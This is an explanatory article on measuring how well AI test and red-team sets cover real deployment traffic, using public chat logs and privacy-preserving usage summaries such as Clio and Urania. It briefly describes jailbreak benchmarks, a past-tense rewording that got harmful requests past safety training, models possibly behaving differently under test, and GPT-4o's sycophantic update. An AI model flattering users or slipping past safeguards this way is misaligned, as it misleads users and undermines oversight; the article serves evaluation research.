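# Measuring How Well AI Test Sets Cover Real Deployment Traffic

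## What it means for a test set to cover real use

Before releasing a language model, developers test it by giving it a chosen set of prompts and checking the replies. "Coverage" usually means how well those prompts represent the ones people will send after release. It matters because developers who find no bad replies in testing want to infer something about the replies users will get.

That conclusion is often shaky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that over 100 experts helped to guide, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they behave in real use. In one experiment it cites, researchers further trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical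 advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In a medical study, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Neither finding shows which prompts the benchmarks lacked. Finding those prompts requires comparing the test prompts with real ones, which takes some vocabulary.

### Prompts, graders and logs

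An evaluation set is a fixed collection of prompts and a rule for scoring the replies. A benchmark is an evaluation set that many people share to compare models. Bengio and colleagues' glossary describes a benchmark's tasks as "often designed to represent real-world usage", but many evaluation sets have another aim. A red-team set, for instance, holds prompts that testers (people or programs) produced while acting as attackers. These are adversarial prompts, which are inputs written or selected to make the model fail.

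A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt meant to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) defines a safety benchmark as a list of pairs, each made up of a seed goal and an attack prompt. The seed goal is a blunt harmful request, such as how to build a bomb, and the attack prompt reworks it to get past the model's safeguards. The model receives the attack prompt, and a judge then compares the reply with the seed goal and returns 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it did not.

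MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, separates safety evaluations from jailbreak evaluations in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). A safety evaluation measures whether a model gives harmful replies to ordinary, sensitive or openly harmful prompts, while a jailbreak evaluation measures whether its safeguards still hold when someone attacks them. Two models' "safety scores" may therefore measure different things.

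In these set-ups, a grader, which can be a model or a person, labels whether a response shows a given failure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used the language model GPT-5 Thinking to grade 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and they caution that their rates are the outputs of fixed grading procedures that may be imperfect. Any failure rate therefore depends on what the grader flagged, and also on what the testers counted. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites the document that Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model, which reports harmful replies on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had drawn five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the document doesn't report how many of those were harmful, so it lacks the rate per reply, which is the one a user would care about.

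A traffic log records what users sent to a deployed model and what came back. These logs are private, and companies usually cannot share them with outsiders, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog. Researchers elsewhere mostly rely on public collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The reference sample is the set of logged conversations, or the usage summary, that stands in for real traffic in a comparison.

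Comparing thousands of test prompts with a reference sample by eye is impractical, so researchers convert each text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, so a computer can measure how similar two prompts are by calculating the distance between their embeddings.

### The deployment distribution and the test distribution

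The deployment distribution, P, gives the relative frequencies of the inputs that a released model receives. The test distribution, Q, gives the relative frequencies of the inputs in an evaluation or red-team set.

P means little without a stated product, period and unit of counting. Williams and colleagues analysed ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, but they left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and requests made through other companies' software, so their P describes only the remaining traffic. The unit of counting also affects P. Suppose one user asks a single coding question and another sends 40 messages in one role-play conversation. Coding is half of this traffic if we count conversations, but about 2% if we count messages.

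Now write $f(x)$ for the probability that the model's reply to input $x$ shows the failure in question. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. (It is a probability, and not simply yes or no, because the same prompt can draw a different reply each time.) The failure rate in deployment and the failure rate in the test are then

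$$F_P=\sum_x P(x)\,f(x), \qquad F_Q=\sum_x Q(x)\,f(x).$$

The same $f$ appears in both, provided that the model behaves the same way when someone is testing it, which is not always true. Only the weights differ. Subtracting gives

$$F_P-F_Q=\sum_x \big[P(x)-Q(x)\big]\,f(x).$$

The choice of test prompts matters because $f$ varies between inputs. A model may answer one question safely every time and another badly half the time, so it matters a good deal how much weight each input gets.

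Kaur considers an extreme case in which a model fails only on inputs in some region A, which makes up almost none of the test set and almost all of the traffic. The model could then pass every test and still fail nearly every user. Real cases are presumably less lopsided, but the same reasoning applies: a clean result on Q does not, by itself, bound the failure rate under P. Bounding it requires some link between the two distributions, and measuring coverage is one way to check for that link.

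Besides a test distribution that represents deployment, Kaur requires enough prompts to tell a real difference from noise. Success also has to carry over to prompts outside the set, which it won't if the model has only learned to refuse certain wordings. Even if Q matched P perfectly, the size of the test set would still be a problem. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure can easily be too rare to show up in the test but common enough to happen after release.

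Most messages longer than a few words never recur word for word, so analysts can't estimate $P(x)$ for each text. Instead, they group the inputs into categories called cells, such as topics, task types or clusters of similar texts, and compare $P$ and $Q$ cell by cell.

A hypothetical assistant's traffic falls into five cells. Counted by message, it is 40% coding, 30% writing, 15% health questions, 10% role-play and 5% harmful requests. The developer tests the assistant on 1,000 prompts.

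| Cell | Share of traffic (P) | Test prompts | Share of test set (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 100 | 10% |
| Writing | 30% | 100 | 10% |
| Health questions | 15% | 0 | 0% |
| Role-play | 10% | 200 | 20% |
| Harmful requests | 5% | 600 | 60% |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 100% |

All the numbers are made up. A real division would have more cells and less clear boundaries between them. For example, a role-play can contain a harmful request, and someone has to decide which cell to count it in.

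### Three questions behind one word

"Coverage" has more than one meaning. A table in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares traditional evaluations with a newer method, which replays past user conversations through an unreleased model. It rates traditional evaluations as better at covering rare, severe risks, and the newer method as better at covering the range of risks likely to appear in ordinary traffic.

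Coverage can mean that the test prompts resemble what users send, that they reach every kind of use, or that they would expose the failures that matter. A test set can do any one of these without doing the other two.

A hypothetical pharmacy chain has a chat assistant. Customers mostly ask whether a prescription is ready, but they also ask about opening hours, side effects, children's doses and about two dozen other things. The assistant's one dangerous fault is that when a parent gives a child's weight in pounds, it sometimes treats the number as kilograms and recommends too much medicine.

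One tester copies 1,000 messages about prescription status out of the log. The prompts are realistic because users wrote them, but they cover only one kind of request and don't reveal the fault. A colleague writes one question for each kind of request, including children's doses, in textbook prose with all weights in kilograms. This set covers every kind of request but doesn't resemble what customers type, and the assistant passes because it handles kilograms correctly. A third tester suspects the mix-up over units and writes 50 contrived puzzles full of pounds and ounces. These reveal the overdoses immediately, even though they resemble no real conversation and cover only one of the many kinds of request.

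A test set can include many examples of a kind of use without exposing its failures. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which just putting a harmful request into the past tense got it past a model's safety training. A test set could hold hundreds of harmful requests in the present tense without including one that gets past that training. Embeddings may not help much in finding this gap, because two requests that differ only in tense mean nearly the same thing and will probably have similar embeddings.

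A test can use realistic inputs and still fail to expose a problem. In spring 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI had run evaluation sets on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Its experts had also talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and it had run A/B tests, in which a small number of real users tried the new version and so supplied real inputs. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company as admitting that its offline evaluations "generally looked good" and that the users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. In his view OpenAI's biggest mistake was to overrule the vibe checks on the basis of those results.

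But no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy specifically. Realistic inputs may well have drawn out the flattery, and users who enjoy flattery will not report it as a fault. Exposing a failure therefore takes both an input that triggers it and a grader that checks for it. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that when replayed traffic provides representative inputs, coverage depends largely on simulating enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in them.

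### Estimating how often and finding the worst

The purpose of testing determines which of the three questions matters most. OpenAI describes two "intertwined" goals of testing before release. One is to stress-test the model in situations that are very unlikely to occur in deployment. The other is to learn what kinds of misbehaviour the model shows in general, including kinds not seen before, and to predict how often each will occur.

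Jones and colleagues define quantities that make the contrast exact. The behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some chosen threshold. The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among $n$ queries,

$$\max_{1\le i\le n} f(x_i).$$

A frequency is an average over all queries, so estimating it requires test inputs in roughly the proportions of P, or a correction for the difference. A maximum depends only on the worst query, so adding a million harmless prompts to a test set lowers the average but doesn't change the maximum. A tester looking for the worst case can therefore take prompts from anywhere, in any proportion, as long as they include the worst one.

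A model's failure rate on its worst input can be many orders of magnitude higher than its overall failure rate. If one input in ten million produces a dangerous reply half the time, it adds only 0.00000005 to the overall rate. No ordinary estimate of frequency would detect this failure, but it may still be the most important fact about the model. On the other hand, a model that gives slightly wrong advice on 2% of health questions could mislead a very large number of people without any single reply being severely harmful. Bengio and colleagues define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Estimating frequencies addresses the probability, while searching for the worst reply mostly addresses the severity.

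If the invented assistant's developer wanted to find the worst reply, making 600 of the 1,000 test requests harmful is a natural choice, but the developer would still need to explain why none are about health. A developer who wanted to know how often users will get a bad reply would need to explain both the number of harmful requests and the lack of health questions.

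## Public chat logs as samples of real use

The invented assistant's traffic shares were given, but a real product's shares have to be estimated from a log. People outside the company usually have to use a public log from another product. Chatbots differ in the requests they receive, so that log can misstate the shares.

### There is no single deployment distribution

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sorted user messages from five chatbots by topic. Requests for information made up 63% of messages on Perplexity, a search-oriented assistant, and 34% on ChatGPT. The mix also changes over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks on Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, while requests to generate text rose from 6% to 12%. Individual users hardly changed their habits. The mix shifted mainly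 because new users asked for different things, so a developer who kept sampling the same users would miss most of the change.

Measured failure rates and traffic shares both depend on whether users, conversations or messages are counted. Suppose an assistant has ten users. Nine of them each have one conversation about cooking and send two messages. The tenth, a programmer, has 11 conversations about code and sends 12 messages in each. Coding then accounts for 10% of users, 55% of conversations (11 of 20) and 88% of messages (132 of 150).

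Now suppose the assistant gives a bad reply to 10% of coding messages and 1% of cooking messages. A tester who draws messages at random will measure a failure rate of 8.9%. The measured rate is about 6% if the tester first draws a conversation and then a message from it, and 1.9% if the tester first draws a user. All three figures are correct, but the company can use the 8.9% to estimate how many bad replies to expect, while the 1.9% is nearer to the rate a typical user experiences.

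Real logs can be just as lopsided. Before analysing the largest release of WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations, Hicke and Tomlinson removed internet addresses that looked like shared networks or had more than 161 conversations. The 3,099 addresses they removed, out of about 1.8 million, accounted for about a fifth of the conversations.

Users are also an unreliable unit of analysis. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of WildChat's users have a single conversation. But WildChat identifies users by IP address, and addresses change, so some of these users are probably returning people counted again.

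### How researchers collected the logs

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat by putting two free chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host AI demos. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Neither required an account, but to use them, visitors had to accept a data collection agreement and then confirm, in a second message, that the researchers could publish or share their data.

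The first release covers April 2023 to the end of April 2024, and GPT-3.5 handled 76% of its conversations. The researchers removed names, phone numbers and other personal details, and replaced each IP address with a code, but kept the visitor's country and state. English accounts for 53% of the turns (a turn is one user message and its reply), followed by Chinese at 13% and Russian at 12%.

LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations with 25 models, all from April to August 2023. According to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), they come from a demo of the chatbot Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) explains that a visitor to the Arena asks a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and ranks them. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), the paper that introduced the log, notes that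 the site's users knew they were talking to language models. About 78% of the turns are in English. The release has no timestamps or user identifiers, as *RAW* (2026) points out, so nobody can use it to track changes over time or count by user.

WildChat-4.8M extends WildChat to July 2025 and adds conversations with later OpenAI models such as GPT-4o and o1. Its public version contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), so it has about 3.2 million conversations, not the 4.8 million its name suggests.

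ShareChat instead collected conversations that users had made public through their chatbot's link-sharing feature. Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for such links to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. ChatGPT accounted for 72% of the conversations they found and Claude for less than 1%.

The table gives averages from the WildChat and ShareChat papers. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process.

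| Log | Conversations | Period | Turns per conversation | Tokens per user message | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | 1,039,785 | Apr 2023–Apr 2024 | 2.54 | 296 | 68 |
| WildChat-4.8M, public version | 3,199,860 | Apr 2023–Jul 2025 | 1.61 | 1,993 | 76 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | Apr–Aug 2023 | 2.02 | 70 | 65 |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | Apr 2023–Oct 2025 | 4.62 | 135 | 95 |

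### What the logs contain

Most WildChat conversations are short. In the first release, about 59% have a single turn and only 3.7% have more than ten. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, drew a random sample of roughly 100,000 WildChat conversations for OpenAI. About 67% had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Greetings belong in a representative sample because they are real traffic, but a tester who replays this sample will get about 3,000 replies to greetings, where a model has few ways to go wrong.

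It is harder to say what people talk about, because the answer depends on the categories. Zhao and colleagues ran a classifier on a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations. Based on the first turn of those in English, 62% were "assisting or creative writing", 14% analysis and 7% coding. Hicke and Tomlinson used a different classifier with a list of thirty subjects. Among WildChat's less active users, they found 22% creative writing and 14.5% programming, about twice Zhao and colleagues' figure for coding. They also used a later release and averaged over users, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, any quoted share of coding in WildChat should come with the categories used to measure it.

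*WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring chat logs, offers a rougher comparison. Its topic map shows a cluster of requests for Midjourney prompts (instructions for an image generator) in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Repetition is a bigger problem than greetings. Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation "templated" if its first 500 characters opened at least 100 conversations. By this definition, 39% of the public version of WildChat-4.8M is templated, and all of it comes from 774 templates. The most common template sets up a chatbot named Zexy for a group in the game Blockman Go. It occurs 200,698 times, or in 6.3% of the release. People had evidently connected their own programs to the free service.

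Most of this happened after September 2024, and Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything after that date. The copying probably explains why the enlarged release has much longer messages and fewer turns than the original. The copies belong in an estimate of what that server handled, but a tester who wants to know how people chat should count each template once or drop it.

### Which way each log leans

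Comparing a public log with private traffic is the most direct way to see its bias, and Hicke and Tomlinson did this with Bing Copilot. They grouped users by the number of days on which they were active: 1–10 days for low activity and 26 or more for high. These are some of the subjects, as shares of conversations:

| Subject | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity |
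|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

On most of these rows, WildChat's occasional visitors show the same tendencies as Copilot's heaviest users, but more strongly. WildChat's users were also closer to Copilot's heavy users across all thirty subjects. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the groups using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ. WildChat's users were at 0.19 from Copilot's high-activity users and 0.28 from its low-activity users. Copilot is not a neutral baseline, since its users mostly came for factual lookups. The comparison shows that WildChat is unlike Copilot, but measuring how far WildChat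 is from ChatGPT would require ChatGPT's own logs.

Some of the skew towards programming comes from where the service was hosted. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes WildChat, says the service mainly attracted developers and other people connected to the IT sector. Links on Reddit brought in more enthusiasts.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that free access also attracted people with lower incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. The users are anonymous, so these are guesses, but Russian and Chinese addresses do make up about a quarter of the first release. Free access also attracted the bulk jobs behind the templates.

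A chat log collected with consent probably has too few sensitive requests, because someone with a confidential contract or a worrying test result has good reason not to paste it into a site that announces it will publish the conversation. Anonymity may have the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues suspect that not having to register encouraged conversations people would avoid elsewhere, and a moderation tool flagged more user messages in WildChat than in LMSYS-Chat-1M or ShareChat. The public version of WildChat-4.8M leaves such conversations out, so whether WildChat has too many or too few harmful requests depends on the release.

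ShareChat's users mostly typed without researchers in mind and decided afterwards what to make public. Yan and colleagues expect this to favour conversations that users found appropriate or valuable. It may also favour long ones, although average length differs greatly between products (5.28 turns on ChatGPT and 1.41 on Perplexity). They recommend using ShareChat and WildChat together, since neither is ground truth. If two logs with opposite biases give similar shares for some kind of request, the estimate is more believable. But a comparison of the two logs mixes several differences, including how researchers collected them and which model versions people were using, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cautions about its own use of them.

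The main distortion in LMSYS-Chat-1M is that visitors came to compare models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* describes the log's conversations as shorter than WildChat's, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. A benchmark may look more realistic than it is when compared with this log, because some of the log's prompts are themselves test questions.

All these logs underrepresent what people now do with newer products. Most of WildChat's first release consists of conversations with GPT-3.5, and people presumably didn't keep asking for things it couldn't do. Prompts in *Search Arena* (2025), a public collection of chats with models that can search the web, are about a tenth as long as WildChat's, so a single added feature can come with a very different kind of request. Sheahan and Carroll note that WildChat largely lacks the long, multi-step tasks with tools that people now give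 to AI agents. Williams and colleagues, who used WildChat as a substitute for private traffic, say that agentic products would need a separate check.

These logs also aren't designed to sample company accounts or the calls that other software makes through a paid API. WildChat's templated prompts look like such calls, but people ran them through a free chat page, so they are unlikely to match what businesses pay for.

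Missing traffic is a worse problem than skewed traffic. If a log has twice as much programming as the product does, an analyst can give each programming conversation half the weight, but no weighting can make up for conversations that the log doesn't contain.

### How far prompts shift within one log

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) asked how much the prompts in WildChat's first release differ from one another. Their framework, LENS, uses the opening messages of English conversations, which they divided by time (12 periods), user group (how early someone first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day) and place (nine regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo).

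One study compared two sets of prompts by taking 1,000 from each and computing a score called MAUVE. The method turns each prompt into an embedding, groups the embeddings into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two sets. A score near 1 means the sets have almost the same mix of prompts, and a score near 0 means they barely overlap.

Random samples from the whole log scored 0.96 against each other, which gives a baseline for "no shift". The average score was 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, and only 0.05 between places. The size of the shift depends on the measure used. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, gave values much closer to the random baseline.

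Seegmiller and Preum then tested whether such shifts hurt models trained on user prompts. For example, they fine-tuned (further trained) one copy of a small open model on prompts from Tokyo and ChatGPT's replies to them, and another copy, the "oracle", on the same kind of data from California. Both copies answered 100 new prompts from California, and GPT-4o judged which answer to each was better. The researchers ran 192 such pairings with each of three base models.

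| Training and test prompts differ in | Mismatched model loses | Mismatched model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 88% | 2% |
| Place | 88% | 1% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The paper's headline "73% average loss" is the average of the loss rates, so it means that the mismatched model lost 73% of its comparisons on average, not that its answers were 73% worse.

The effect of time looks modest, with 44% of comparisons lost and 37% won. One reason may be that the oracle in these pairings trained on everything up to and including the test period, so the two models had similar training data.

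The results for user groups and places are so one-sided that they are hard to interpret. User groups differ slightly less than time periods do by MAUVE, yet the mismatched model lost twice as often on user groups. The size of a shift in MAUVE evidently doesn't show how much the shift will matter. Repetition might explain some of the gap. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that high-volume users send the same template repeatedly, and an oracle trained on those users' prompts could have seen near-copies of the test prompts. Language may also contribute, since one of their examples from Paris is in French even though they had restricted the data to English.

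LENS shows that prompts drift over time. As the gap between training and test periods widened, MAUVE fell and losses tended to grow, all within about 13 months. A tester who uses WildChat's first release in late 2026 faces a gap of more than two years. However, LENS measures the effect of training a model on the wrong prompts, which differs somewhat from testing it on them, so its results don't show how far off a failure rate from an old log would be.

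## Privacy-preserving summaries of private traffic

A company that can't share its private logs can still publish a summary of the kinds of request it receives and the share of conversations devoted to each. Testers can use the summary as the reference sample if it is accurate and detailed enough.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use its chatbot, Claude, without staff reading the chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) illustrate the process in *Clio* with conversations from WildChat. In one, a user wants a social media caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing.

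Clio first extracts "facets", which are attributes of the conversation. Ordinary code counts the turns, while a small Claude model identifies the language and describes what the user wanted. Its instructions are to write at most two sentences and to leave out names, places and other identifying details. For this conversation, it wrote that the user wanted a caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses. (Video marketing had already become digital marketing.)

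Next, Clio turns each description into an embedding and groups the embeddings with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters, k, by assigning each to the nearest of k centres. For a large sample, k can be in the thousands.

A larger Claude model then names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 descriptions from inside the cluster and the 50 closest ones from outside, so that the name distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. The caption request ended up in the cluster named "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".

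Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Claude then arranges the rest in a hierarchy by proposing broader categories and assigning each cluster to one. For example, captions go under social media content, which goes under digital marketing. Claude also audits the cluster descriptions and removes any that contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

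Clio's developers tested its accuracy on 19,476 conversations that Claude wrote in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set covering 18 harmful topics, it got 84% right. In both tests Clio had the list of topics and only had to match its own small clusters to it, so the 94% shows that Clio can recover the shares of broad topics, but not that the small clusters are right.

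Tamkin and colleagues manually reviewed 200 conversation summaries and judged 96% of them accurate. The most common mistake was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation about several topics. They also found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

A Claude model audited Clio's privacy by rating texts from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of a sample of 5,000 raw conversations scored 1 or 2. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and no cluster description scored below 4. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio and concluded that systems with layered protections of this kind can still leak private information.

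Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations from individual users on its Free and Pro plans during one week in October 2024. According to the company's announcement, *Clio* (2024), web and mobile app development made up over 10% of these conversations, education more than 7%, and business strategy and operations nearly 6%. There were also thousands of smaller clusters, including crossword hints, dream interpretation and disaster preparedness.

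### What a formal guarantee costs

Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions, while differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that holds whether or not they do. It requires that adding or removing any one conversation barely change the probability of any published result, so readers can learn very little about whether that conversation was in the data.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a differentially private counterpart to Clio at Google. In their definition, $M$ is the procedure that produces the summary, $x$ and $x'$ are two collections that differ by one conversation, and $E$ is any set of possible outputs. The guarantee is that

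$$\Pr[M(x)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(x')\in E]+\delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, one conversation can change the probability of a result by at most a factor of about 1.1, plus the small allowance $\delta$.

Urania gets this guarantee by adding random noise. It chooses cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means, adds noise to the cluster sizes, and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final summary receives only the most common keywords, so it has no private details to repeat.

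Privacy protection makes the summaries less detailed. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured what share of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each total below is the sum of the $\varepsilon$ values for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the keyword list.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Share of topics kept |
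|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters also fell, from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest. Between the "very low" and "low" settings, Urania lost only 11% of its summaries but 36% of its topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, which would be worse for a coverage study than losing topics at random, but they couldn't determine which kinds.

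Even the strictest setting, $\varepsilon=5$, gives a fairly weak formal guarantee, since it allows one conversation to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 150. The loosest allows a factor of about 24 million. These are worst-case limits, and actual leaks may be far smaller. The guarantee applies to one conversation at a time, so it is weaker for someone who has had 50 conversations about the same illness.

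A language model judge preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones 62–70% of the time. But a summary can describe the conversations it covers well and still omit most topics. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes Google's later application of the method to image-generation prompts.

### Comparing a test set with a published summary

In 2026 Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let outside researchers design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI-evaluation non-profit METR each analysed about 250,000 conversations. They never saw the conversations, only the cluster descriptions and counts, which Anthropic then made public.

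A tester could use a list like this in four steps:

1. Summarise each test prompt with the instructions Clio uses for real conversations, so that both sides of the comparison are equally abstract.
2. Use embeddings to find the published clusters closest to each summary.
3. Have a person or model choose the cluster that fits, or "none of these".
4. Compare each cluster's share of the test set with its share of traffic.

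The "none" option is important. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers that Claude will give an answer for every conversation if the question requires one, even when it has little evidence.

Here is an invented result for a test set of 1,000 prompts:

| Published cluster | Share of traffic | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| Debug web applications | 14% | 31% |
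| Explain school subjects | 9% | 24% |
| Draft workplace emails | 8% | 0% |
| All other published clusters | 61% | 38% |
| No published cluster | 8% | 7% |

According to the table, the test set has no prompts about workplace emails, which make up 8% of traffic. The 7% of test prompts in the last row, which fit no published cluster, may resemble the 8% of traffic missing from the list, or they may be requests that no user has ever made.

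### Why usage reports don't line up

Usage reports could also serve as references. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that three topics, "Practical Guidance", "Seeking Information" and "Writing", account for nearly 80% of conversations, and that programming accounts for a relatively small share. Their data comes from consumer use, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the sample size as 1.5 million conversations. Almost any general test set will include all three topics, so a match at this level of detail is weak evidence of coverage.

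The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude, particularly for work. Past editions sorted tasks by occupation and wage level (Anthropic, 2026). For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic had Claude answer set questions about each transcript, including whether the conversation was for work, education or personal use. The June edition is more useful for tracking change because Anthropic now samples some conversations every day, whereas earlier editions each relied on a seven-day sample.

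These reports classify the same kinds of request differently. Suppose a student asks why the loop in a Python assignment never ends. In the ChatGPT study, this might count as programming or as tutoring, which belongs to "Practical Guidance". Clio might put it in a coding cluster or an education cluster, and the Economic Index might record it as a programmer's task with an educational purpose. The units also differ, since Chatterji and colleagues classified messages and Anthropic's 2024 figures count conversations.

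Programming's smaller share in the ChatGPT study may therefore reflect different users, different categories or both. Averaging the reports would mix these differences. It is safer to choose the report on the most similar product and sort the test prompts by that report's definitions. The tester can then repeat the comparison with another report.

### The uses that a summary leaves out

Dropping small clusters protects people with unusual requests, but it also removes those requests from the reference. Suppose a company samples 250,000 conversations and publishes only clusters with at least 100. A use that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will appear about 25 times in the sample, so the company will drop it. If the product handles five million conversations a day, about 500 of them will involve that use.

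A larger sample would help only if k-means gave the rare use its own cluster instead of grouping it with a more common use. In the imaginary pharmacy assistant's log, messages that give a child's weight in pounds might fall into a large cluster called "Ask about children's doses". A test set that gives every weight in kilograms would then seem to cover that cluster.

Summaries can therefore reveal common uses that are untested but can't confirm that tests cover the rare ones. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. They add that privacy protections may also hide discussions of some public figures and organisations, and such discussions aren't necessarily rare.

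Anthropic hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the pilot's data for two weeks. They couldn't identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. This will remove more of the uncommon uses, so the gap may well grow.

Company staff also reviewed the pilot's clusters by hand and changed or removed some, affecting 3% to 4.3% of conversations in each study. They shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users got around Claude's safeguards. Publishing these descriptions could help attackers, but a red team would also most like to compare them with its own prompts.

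### Errors that outsiders can't check

The published clusters contain errors as well as gaps. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, yet each conversation goes into only one cluster. The company sometimes merges clusters that are too small to publish, so one entry may combine unrelated activities. Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Small differences in a table like the invented one above may therefore mean nothing. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using the open-ended clusters only to see what each category contains.

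Descriptions of harm are particularly unreliable. In Clio, Claude is instructed to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and it tends to exaggerate minor problems. For example, it can describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". The 2024 accuracy figures apply to conversation topics, not to judgments about how Claude behaved.

Outsiders can't find these mistakes by reading the conversations. In the pilot, researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. But Anthropic found that some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. The Imperial College audit tested whether the summaries exposed users, not whether they were accurate. Anthropic also keeps Clio's values of k secret, because they could help someone work out how much coordinated abuse would fail to show up as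 a distinct cluster.

### Finding uses that no tester listed

The best argument for these summaries is that they don't depend on a tester's list of likely uses. Tamkin and colleagues found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they formed a coordinated spam operation, and the company removed the accounts. In another cluster, they found accounts using the same elaborate prompt to generate sexual role-play.

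Clio also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged requests for CV advice and discussions of combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. Few testers would think to include combat statistics in a safety evaluation, but they can easily write such prompts once they know about the cluster.

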